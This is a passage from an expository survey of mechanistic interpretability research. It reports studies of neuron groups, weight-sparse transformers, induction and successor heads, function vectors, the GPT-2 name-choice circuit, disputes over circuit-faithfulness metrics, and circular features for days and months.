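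A search that tests neurons one at a time could miss such sets. For example, one group of six neurons favours words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of the six did almost no damage, but removing all six changed the probability of the model's preferred word by 0.42 on average.

But Shilov and colleagues could explain very little of the model this way. One of their groups accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 per cent of new prompts, and for twelve or more layers on only 3.3 per cent. The remaining prompts may involve computations that don't reduce to a few neurons, or the search may have missed the right groups.

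Neurons in a small circuit are not necessarily monosemantic. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested how easily the examples that activate one unit can be told from those that activate another. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features at their strongest activations but noticeably worse over their full range, so a neuron whose top examples share one meaning may mix several in its weaker ones. Neurons also miss some narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the best feature and the best neuron and looked at the text that activated each most strongly. The feature fired on the right phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases, and the neuron in almost none.

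Neurons do much better on the agreement test. Some transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski checked which features reappear when a transcoder is trained again from a different random start. In a dictionary of 32,000 features, about 94 per cent of the 8,100 neuron copies reappeared, but only about 9 per cent of the others did. Neuron copies are therefore much more likely than other features to reflect the network rather than an accident of training the dictionary.

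If small sets of neurons represent the plural, a researcher could monitor it by reading a few hundred activations, without training an SAE. Removing it would be riskier, because ablating neuron 12056 to suppress English plurals would probably also affect Spanish verbs.

### Networks trained with few connections

One can also train a network so that its neurons are easier to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small models of Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes training less likely to spread a concept over many neurons. For 20 simple tasks, the circuits in the sparse models had about a sixteenth as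 many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in the first MLP is positive at either kind of mark, and another is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where its sign determines the closing mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models.

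Researchers can use an account this detailed to predict a model's mistakes. One model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did close long nested lists wrongly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable ordinary ones. If a model's size is fixed, making it sparser also worsens its text prediction. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights is more capable and easier to interpret, but the researchers have not kept models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even in these models, the circuits for harder tasks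 spread some concepts over several nodes that also have other functions. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful to any network, or that their models were still too narrow.

To study ordinary models, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with linear maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

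## Copying repeated text: attention heads

The agreement experiment on Llama left every attention head working, so it did not test whether heads are part of the plural's physical basis. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) mentions heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps a model choose pronouns and verb forms. The heads it explains in most detail perform a simpler task, continuing a stretch of text that has occurred before.

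### Where to look and what to copy

A head has four weight matrices, Q, K, V and O, for query, key, value and output. Let xᵢ be the residual stream at position i. To determine how much position i draws on position j, the head computes a score

sᵢⱼ = (Q xᵢ) · (K xⱼ)

The query Q xᵢ and the key K xⱼ are short vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers. The head turns the scores into proportions,

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

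and adds this to the residual stream at position i:

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ O V xⱼ

Q and K affect only the proportions, and O and V affect only what the head copies, so Elhage and colleagues analyse each head as a query–key circuit and an output–value circuit.

This separation causes errors in models with a single attention layer. If one head raises the probability of "mind" in "keep … in mind" and of "bay" in "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The query–key circuit lets both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the output–value circuit then raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay", whichever word is attending. Elhage and colleagues frequently found errors of this kind in the weights.

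The transformer's design makes each head a distinct unit, somewhat as a ReLU makes each neuron one. Each head combines information from different positions in its own proportions, so if two heads attend to different positions, mixing their contents changes the output. The axes inside a head are arbitrary, because rotating the numbers that V produces, and rotating O to compensate, leaves the product O V unchanged. The boundary between two heads is arbitrary only if they always attend to the same positions in the same proportions, because they then act as one larger head.

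### Completing A B … A

If the nonsense tokens "vex bol tam vex" come from a text that is repeating itself, "bol" should come next. A transformer can make this prediction with two attention heads in different layers.

In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends to the previous position and copies information about its token. The vector at position 2 then encodes both its own token, "bol", and the one before it, "vex". In the later layer, an induction head computes its query at position 4 from "vex" and its key at position 2 from the copied information about "vex", so the two match. If position 2 scores 4 and the other three score 0, position 2 receives exp(4) / (exp(4) + 3), or about 95 per cent of the attention. The output–value circuit then copies "bol" to position 4 and raises the probability of "bol" as the next token.

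The induction head finds "bol" through the token before it, and nothing about "bol" itself affects the score. A picture of the head's attention would show a line from the second "vex" to "bol", which correctly shows where the prediction came from, but it would not show the previous-token head that made the prediction possible. Barez and colleagues recount a dispute, soon after transformers appeared, over whether such attention patterns are enough to explain a model.

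Elhage and colleagues tested the account on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary language statistics don't help, and the induction heads still attended to the right positions. The weights were also consistent with the account. In every induction head of their two-layer model, tokens on average matched themselves in the query–key circuit and raised their own probability in the output–value circuit.

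In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that when a modified transformer is trained on a minimal task, its weights stay within a 19-dimensional subspace. They also found that three of those dimensions account for the emergence of an induction head, which is a more compact description than most proposed units have.

Different models may copy repeated text in different ways. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2, in which the earlier head finds the previous "vex" and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the position after it. An induction head is therefore easier to define by what it does than by a pattern in its weights. Olsson and colleagues count a head as an induction head if, on a repeated sequence of random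 tokens, it attends to the token that followed the current one last time and makes the model more likely to predict that token.

### Causal and correlational evidence

Olsson and colleagues studied whether induction heads explain in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict what follows. They measured this ability by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. They offered six arguments, based on 34 models, that induction heads might account for most of this ability in transformers of any size.

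The broadest evidence is a correlation. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and in the same period the gap between the two tokens grew abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. (A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position as at the earlier one.) One-layer models, which cannot chain two heads, showed neither change.

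Changes in the models' predictions on the opening of the first Harry Potter book also suggest copying. The models became better at completing "Dursleys", which recurs, and worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". But a common cause could explain why the two changes coincide. For instance, the models might have learned at that point to combine layers in general, which would allow induction heads and other mechanisms to form together. The timing is also weaker evidence for the large models, because the researchers had only 15 snapshots of each one's training.

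In one of two intervention experiments, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that every head could blend each position's key with the key of the position before it, which removes the need for a separate previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. This is good evidence that induction is enough to produce the jump in in-context learning, though large models may also use other mechanisms.

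In the other experiment, the researchers removed heads from trained models. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. For small models with MLPs, they called the evidence only suggestive, because a head may matter through its interaction with an MLP, and removing one head may have little effect if another does similar work. They did not run this experiment on their large models.

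The remaining arguments make the hypothesis plausible for large models but do not test it. The researchers could explain the mechanism from the weights of small models, and their measurements changed smoothly from small models to large ones. They also found induction heads in a model with 13 billion parameters that did more than literal copying. One attended to the corresponding words in English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another matched lines by category in a list that labelled "March snake" and "June lion" as 0 and "January kiwi" as 1. When the model had to predict a label, about 65 per cent of this head's attention went to earlier lines of the same category, such as a month and an animal, even though the words were different.

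### Heads that carry a task

Literal induction doesn't help much with the prompt "hot: cold, up: down, big:", because "big" has not appeared before. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a small number of heads carry a "function vector", a compact representation of the task that such examples demonstrate. When they added this vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples, the model performed the task.

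To find these heads, one first averages each head's output over many correct prompts for a task. One then shuffles the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might go with "down", and the prompt no longer shows what the task is. Finally, one replaces a single head's output with its average from the correct prompts:

score(head) = f(shuffled prompt, output replaced) − f(shuffled prompt)

where f is the model's score for the right answer. The function vector for the task is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads.

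*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models, the top 2 per cent of heads on each measure did not overlap, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. However, the typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the typical induction head ranked similarly high on the function-vector measure. Removing the strongest induction heads therefore tends to remove some heads that carry task information as well.

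Yin and Steinhardt tested the two kinds of head separately by removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, and vice versa. They then gave each model ten examples of a task, followed by a new question. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing the function-vector heads lowered it substantially, and the difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

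This result does not contradict Olsson and colleagues' ablations, because the two studies measured different abilities. When Yin and Steinhardt instead measured the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference in importance shrank with model size. Function-vector heads mattered more in the larger models for learning a task from examples, which is what most people now mean by in-context learning.

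Induction heads can still be essential when the task depends on recurring tokens. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested three models on invented token sequences. With all induction heads set to zero, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

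In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as strong induction heads and lost that behaviour as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the opposite direction, and they suspect that learning induction helps the model learn the more abstract function-vector mechanism. Removing function-vector heads that do little induction harms performance, which is hard to reconcile with the alternative explanation that the heads that changed do both jobs and score lower on induction only because they now attend to more things.

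### From Monday to Tuesday

An induction head copies "bol" or "Dursley" equally well, so it can hardly be the physical basis of either. A head is more likely to carry a concept if its output–value circuit changes what it copies in a meaningful way. In *Successor Heads* (2023), Gould, Ong and colleagues found heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", "January" into "February" and "1" into "2".

Researchers took a token's vector after the model's first MLP, multiplied it by a head's V and O matrices, and checked which next token the result scored highest. A head counted as a successor head if it scored the next item in a sequence above every other item for more than half of the test tokens, which included numbers, days, months and letters. Such heads exist in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, although GPT-2 Large has none. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion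 parameters, one head scored eight times as high as the runner-up. In all 64 passages tested with numbered lists, removing this head's direct contribution to the output hurt the prediction of the next number more than removing any other head's.

The head receives the days and numbers from earlier parts of the model rather than storing them itself. Gould and colleagues found that the vector for "February" is roughly the sum of a part for its position, "second", and a part for its sequence, "month". They combined the position part of one token with the sequence part of another and recovered the right token for every held-out pair. The successor head gave the right successor for 90 per cent of the combined vectors.

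A sparse autoencoder also found directions for the last digit of a number. The direction for 2 is present in the vectors for "2", "32", "second" and "February". When the researchers subtracted the direction for 5 from the vector for "fifth" and added the direction for 7, the successor head favoured "eighth".

These edits worked for 89 per cent of numbers from 20 to 29 and 53 per cent of months when the new digit was larger than the old one. They often failed when it was smaller, because the head is biased towards larger values, and they did not work for days or letters. The head must therefore use information that the ten digit directions leave out.

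Still, the head supplies something that its input lacks. When the researchers decoded predictions from the vectors entering the head, fewer than 1 per cent were successors. If "the next one in order" is a concept, this head is a good candidate for its physical basis, at least in this model, because its weights apply the same step to many kinds of sequence.

A concept carried by a function vector is harder to locate in attention heads. The heads write the instruction "give the opposite" into the residual stream as a vector. Todd and colleagues report that these vectors often contain information about the possible answers, but that this information alone is not enough to rebuild them. They also found that adding some of the vectors together made the model perform a combined task. On this evidence, the vector is at least as good a candidate for the physical basis of the concept "opposite" as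 the heads that write it.

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that function vectors are also short-lived, since they worked mostly when taken from the colon just before an answer. The researchers could not get them to work without examples in Google's Gemma 3 models, so the method may not carry over to every model.

### One head with several jobs

Gould and colleagues then studied the Pythia successor head in ordinary text. Finding successors accounted for 38 per cent of its contribution to better predictions. In other passages it copied an earlier token, favoured a number larger than one it had attended to, or completed an acronym, such as by raising the probability of "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (". The researchers could not classify 29 per cent of its contribution.

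The successor head seems to be polysemantic. Preferring a larger number could be a loose version of finding the successor, but completing acronyms is hard to fit into the same operation. Removing the head to stop a model from counting would probably make the model worse at acronyms too. The induction heads that also translate are a less serious problem for the idea that heads are units. Matching identical tokens is a special case of matching similar ones, so these heads may perform one operation on more abstract inputs.

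A head may perform several tasks simply because it has the capacity. It can move dozens of numbers at once, and Elhage and colleagues point out that this makes it unwieldy for small tasks such as detecting whether a text is in the past or present tense. They suggested that combinations of heads might handle such tasks, but a single head could also handle several of them.

### One job across several heads

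Induction takes two heads, a previous-token head and an induction head, and removing either would break it. More complicated behaviour, such as choosing the right name to end a sentence, can involve several kinds of head. Two heads can also work as one. If a head in an early layer copies information from one position to another, and a later head copies it onward, the pair has its own attention pattern and output–value matrix, which are the products of the two heads' patterns and matrices. Elhage and colleagues call such pairs virtual attention heads.

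Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers, and about 508,000 pairs of heads in different layers that could form virtual heads. Elhage and colleagues found that virtual heads contributed little in the two-layer model they studied, but they expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models.

Heads in the same layer can also perform one operation together, because the residual stream adds up their outputs. Suppose two heads attend to the same plural noun, and one writes (1, 1) while the other writes (1, −1). Later layers receive the sum, (2, 0). If the first coordinate represents the plural, the sum represents only the plural, although each head's output also has a nonzero second coordinate. If heads shared enough operations in this way, a model could have more operations than heads, just as a layer in superposition has more features than neurons. Some researchers therefore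 look for components of the weights that can span several heads.

Function vectors can also be built from different sets of heads. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selected heads by how far their outputs on a task's prompts differed from those expected from ordinary text, instead of by replacing outputs. On one task, only two of its ten heads were among the ten that the replacement method chose, yet vectors built from either set had some success, scoring between 0.27 and 0.40. The particular heads fail the agreement test here, although both methods recover something that makes the model perform the task.

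### A concept as a way of moving information

If heads were the physical basis of concepts, having a concept would mean being able to perform an operation on information as it moves through a text, such as repeating an item or replacing it with the next one in a sequence. This account fits relations like "the same as before" and "the next in order" much better than it fits objects like the Golden Gate Bridge. It would also explain how 1,024 heads could be useful to a model with far more than 1,024 concepts, since one induction head can copy any token in the vocabulary.

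A researcher could monitor such a concept by recording when the head acts. She would have to measure how much information the head copies as well as its attention pattern, because when there is no match, an induction head puts most of its attention on the first token of the text and copies almost nothing from it.

A researcher could remove the concept by stopping the head from writing to the residual stream. In "The keys to the cabinet", disabling every head that carries grammatical number forward would probably make the model get the verb form wrong. The vector at "keys" could still represent a plural noun, but that information would no longer reach "cabinet".

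## Choosing the right name in a sentence: circuits of attention heads

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". An induction head would predict "the", which followed "to" earlier in the sentence, and a head that copied the latest name would predict "John". GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, gives "Mary" a higher score than "John" in 99.3 per cent of such sentences. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this ability to a circuit of 26 heads.

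The task is known as indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. On average, the right name scored 3.56 higher than the wrong one, making it about 35 times as probable. A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that the 26 heads do roughly this.

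### Path patching

For each sentence, the team prepared a second one from the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". No name is repeated, so nothing marks one of them as the answer. Replacing a head's output on the original sentence with its output on the second removes the head's information about the repeated name but keeps what the two sentences share, such as the fact that a name should come next.

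A plain swap of this kind changes everything downstream. If the score for "Mary" falls, the head may have affected the output directly or through another head. Path patching isolates the connection from one sending head to one receiver, which can be the final output or the query, key or value of a later head:

1. Run the model on both sentences and store the outputs of all heads.
2. Run it on the original sentence again. Give the sender its output from the other sentence, and hold every other head at its stored original output.
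3. Record what would now reach the receiver.
4. Run the original sentence once more with the recorded value at the receiver, and compute everything after it normally.
5. Measure how much the difference between the two names' scores has changed.

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. They found three heads in late layers that directly raise the score of "Mary". On average, 59 per cent of these heads' attention goes to the right name. To check that the heads copy names in general, they passed the vectors for many names through the heads' output–value circuits. Each name was among the top five predictions more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They then looked for the heads that make these three attend to "Mary", and for the heads those depend on.

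| Group | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | At "went", record that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and signal the same thing |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the final "to", read this signal and turn the name movers away from "John" |
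| Name movers | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend like name movers, but lower the score of the name |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Raise the score of "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John. One duplicate-token head and two induction heads fit their groups only loosely. The purpose of the negative name movers is unclear, but Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from assigning too high a probability to a wrong answer.

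The induction heads have their usual attention pattern here, but the circuit uses their output to indicate where "John" occurred before, rather than to predict "went". The researchers didn't work out how the circuit does this.

### The signal for a repeated name

The S-inhibition heads pass on two pieces of information: which name is repeated, and where it first stood. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. When they scrambled the name and kept the position, the score difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When they reversed the position and kept the name, it fell to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". Reversing both gave −3.16, almost as strong a preference for "John" as the model originally had for "Mary". A simple sum describes the results well:

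score difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

where p is 1 for the correct position and −1 for the reversed one, and t is 1 for the correct name, 0 for a random one and −1 for the reversed one. The position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. It is probably a relative position, since adding words at the start of the sentence made no difference.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

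To test the whole circuit, the team ablated all the other heads, replacing each one's output with its average over the three-name sentences. The score difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of it. The team left the MLPs intact. The model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, so the 87 per cent is the result of the 26 heads and the MLPs together.

A faithful circuit can still leave out backups, which is why Arora and colleagues also measured completeness. Wang and colleagues checked for this by removing the same set of heads, K, from the circuit C and from the full model M, and comparing what was left:

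incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

where F is the average score difference. This should be small for every K. It was small for random sets and for whole groups of heads, but when the researchers searched for the worst case, adding one head to K at a time, it reached 3.09. The circuit and the model then behaved very differently, so the circuit is not a full account of how GPT-2 chooses the name. The worst sets usually mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not interpret them.

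Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter, even if only after some other heads have been removed. Removing each of the 26 heads changed the score difference by at least 1 per cent of its original value in at least one such test, which is a low threshold.

Faithfulness proves little by itself, as a comparison with a simpler circuit shows. The simpler circuit had only 13 heads and left out the backup heads, the negative heads and the loosely fitting ones, yet its score came within 0.1 of the full model's. Removing random sets or whole groups of heads showed that it was less complete than the larger circuit, but in the worst case both did about equally badly.

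The researchers also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If GPT-2 finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated the wrong name, "John", as more likely than "Mary" 23 per cent of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was only 0.4 per cent. This is good evidence for the elimination step, although the researchers admit that someone could have devised this test without knowing the circuit.

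### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the heads that contribute most to raising the score of "Mary", the score difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads changed their behaviour. Several that had contributed slightly became the main contributors, and one of the negative name movers began to help. The researchers classed the eight strongest new contributors as backup name movers. Four closely resemble ordinary name movers, while the others are a mixed group, including one that seems to follow the subjects of clauses.

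Nobody designed these backups. Wang and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that they result from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step and so favors networks that still work without them.

Self-repair makes ablation results hard to interpret. A drop of 5 per cent would normally suggest that the name movers are unimportant, but here it measures their contribution minus what the other heads added after the ablation. Path patching avoids this problem when the receiver is the final output, because it holds the other heads at their original values so that they cannot compensate. It therefore shows what a head contributes in normal operation. Somebody who wants to delete an ability also needs ablation, to find out whether the model can do without the head.

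Ablating several components together can reveal a backup. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to briefly remember a planned movement. When experimenters briefly silenced the relevant area in one hemisphere, its activity soon returned to the planned pattern. When they silenced the area in both hemispheres, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. Either hemisphere could preserve the plan without the other. In GPT-2, the equivalent would be to remove the name movers, find what replaces them, remove that as well, and continue until the answer fails. The number of combinations grows too fast to test them all.

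### A concept as a role

If circuits were the physical basis of concepts, a concept would be a role in a process. In this circuit, the early heads detect the repeated name and the S-inhibition heads steer attention away from it, leaving "Mary". No head responds to "the name not yet repeated". That concept describes what the whole process selects, and the model may never represent it in any one place.

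"The repeated name" is different, because the S-inhibition heads write a signal for it and reversing that signal reverses the answer. It therefore passes the activation test much as a direction does. The circuit as a whole explains a behaviour, the choice between two names in 15 kinds of sentence. It also helps us find a state that carries a concept, because it shows where the signal comes from and which heads read it. Showing that the concept is reusable would require finding that the model uses the same signal in other tasks.

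Roles can pass from one head to another, as they do when the backup heads take over. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly stable during training and across model sizes while the heads that carried it out changed. This is a reason to define the concept by the role rather than by a list of heads. But one head can have several roles, as the induction heads do. A researcher could monitor "the repeated name" by reading the S-inhibition heads' output at the last word, but disabling those heads to remove the concept might damage other abilities that depend on them.

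### Scores that depend on the ablation

To test a circuit, an experimenter must decide what to remove and what to put in its place. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six such choices and compare seven earlier studies, no two of which made the same ones. They then retested the name circuit. Cutting connections between heads, instead of replacing whole heads, raised its faithfulness substantially. Replacing outputs with those from a single other sentence, instead of an average, lowered it. Ablating at every word, instead of only where the circuit specifies, also lowered it. The original figure was 87 per cent, but some combinations of choices gave more than 100 and others less than zero, which would mean that the circuit gives "John" the higher score. The version that best matches the original hypothesis, with specific connections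 at specific words, had a median well above 100 per cent.

Even the order of the arithmetic affects a circuit's faithfulness score. Suppose the full model's score differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so averaging first gives a faithfulness of 100 per cent. Computing a percentage for each sentence first gives 75 and 200, which average 137.5. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that computing the percentages first gave substantially higher scores.

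Some of the disagreement is harmless, because different ablations measure different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew because a program had written its weights. One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The circuit therefore needs this connection if ablation means setting its value to zero, which destroys the positions, but not if it means using the value from another input, which changes nothing. Three automatic methods of finding circuits had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit, because earlier researchers had defined that circuit by zeroing while the methods used values from other inputs. Once Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both, all three methods found the correct circuit.

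For the name task, researchers should ablate with zeros if they want to include the mechanism that decides a name comes next, and with averages if they only want to explain the choice between two names. Even under a single method, the scores varied widely between sentences. The middle half spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands. The circuit matches GPT-2 on average partly because it overshoots on some sentences and falls short on others.

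### Many circuits in one small network

Even a perfect score might not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. A network can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". The two algorithms give the same results, and the researchers asked which one the network used.

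The researchers tried every circuit, deleting the rest of the network each time, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the activations of each neuron in a circuit. On average, a circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could represent each intermediate step. To test a match, they changed the step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked that both gave the same output. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm.

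As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. In a bigger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts exaggerate the problem somewhat. Two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection, and circuits were tested only for faithfulness. A completeness test like the one for the name circuit would probably reject some of the 85. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from small amounts of added noise, so there are few chances to catch a wrong explanation. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four. A language model uses its parts for far more tasks, so the problem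 may be smaller there. Still, preferring the simplest circuit did not leave a single circuit in any of these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models to show why.

They leave open whether it matters. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that make identical predictions but posit different underlying entities. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can likewise use both circuits, but a realist about circuits cannot accept both, because the network either computes "A or B" at a given neuron or does not.

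### Circuits for different tasks

A circuit for choosing names should be much the same from one sentence to the next, and different from a circuit for addition. Li and Subramani (2026) tested both properties in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including the name task, addition and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the highest-scoring 10 per cent of units as that example's circuit. A task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of its example circuits. They repeated the procedure with two sets of units, first attention heads and whole MLP blocks, then single MLP neurons, and with two scoring methods, integrated gradients and RelP.

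| | Integrated gradients | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit found in the task's circuit: heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| The same for neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost from ablating a task's own circuit, compared with other tasks' circuits: heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| The same for neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are consistent across examples but hardly specific to a task. Removing the circuit for addition harms performance on the science questions about as much as removing the circuit for those questions. Circuits of neurons are specific but vary from example to example. The two scoring methods also disagree about which heads and blocks matter. Their circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical circuits). That is less than the average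 overlap of 0.56 between the circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks.

Li and Subramani use this to question earlier reports of shared circuits. Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that a task about coloured objects uses 78 per cent of the heads in the name circuit in GPT-2 Medium, which suggests that the two tasks share an algorithm. The shared heads may instead do something that every task needs. In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and the other three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the start of the text.

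The result weakens the case for the original name circuit less than it seems to, because MLP blocks account for much of the overlap and that circuit contains none. Neurons may also have low consistency because most of those in each example's circuit barely matter. A tenth of the neurons in the smallest model is about 23,000, whereas Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 for subject–verb agreement. However, neurons remained much less consistent than heads and MLP blocks even when Li and Subramani kept only the top 1 per cent.

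### Attribution graphs

A common reply is that heads and MLP blocks are too coarse, and that circuits of finer units will do better. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) developed attribution graphs at Anthropic to find such circuits, and Lindsey and colleagues used them to find the steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The method replaces a model's MLPs with a transcoder that spans several layers, so the graph's nodes are sparse features instead of neurons. For a single prompt, it then computes how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and removes the weak connections. The nodes are much easier to name than an MLP block.

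Li and Subramani did not test these transcoders, which take a lot of compute to train, but they repeated their experiment with SAE features in one Gemma 2 model. Feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. This is preliminary evidence that finer units do not remove the trade-off. An attribution graph describes one prompt at a time, so it cannot show by itself that the model handles other prompts in the same way. It also describes a substitute for the model, and whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct appears in the graph as an unexplained error.

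The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they can show what a head copied but not why it attended to one word rather than another. On the name task, such a graph could trace "Mary" from its place in the sentence to the output, but it would leave out the work of the S-inhibition heads, which affect the answer mainly by changing where the name movers attend.

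## Days of the week and clock arithmetic: circles and algorithms

Researchers usually read the vectors that pass through a circuit one direction at a time. This suits a concept such as sentiment, which runs from bad to good. A line suits the days of the week less well, because it puts Monday and Sunday at opposite ends even though they are adjacent. On a circle, each day can sit between the day before and the day after. If a language model stores the days this way, no single direction represents the whole concept.

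### Finding the circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) first defines when a feature needs more than one dimension. Such a feature is irreducible, meaning that no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude are reducible if they vary independently, because they are then two one-dimensional features. Dog breeds may take up many dimensions, but they are reducible because each breed can have its own direction, active only when the others are not. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates constrain each other and are rarely zero.

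The team searched for such features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE tends to represent a circle with many directions, each pointing to a different part of it, because the sparsity penalty discourages using two directions that are almost always both active. These many directions resemble one another, so the researchers grouped an SAE's directions by similarity, rebuilt the model's activations from one group at a time, and looked at the dimensions in which the results varied most.

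The researchers found rings in GPT-2 small for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century, all in calendar order. They also found rings for days and months in Mistral 7B, an open model. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the ring for days ranked 9th on a combined score for irreducibility, the ring for years 15th, and the ring for months 28th. The researchers found few other shapes that they could interpret, and they did not know whether the method had missed some or there were few to find.

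### Moving Monday

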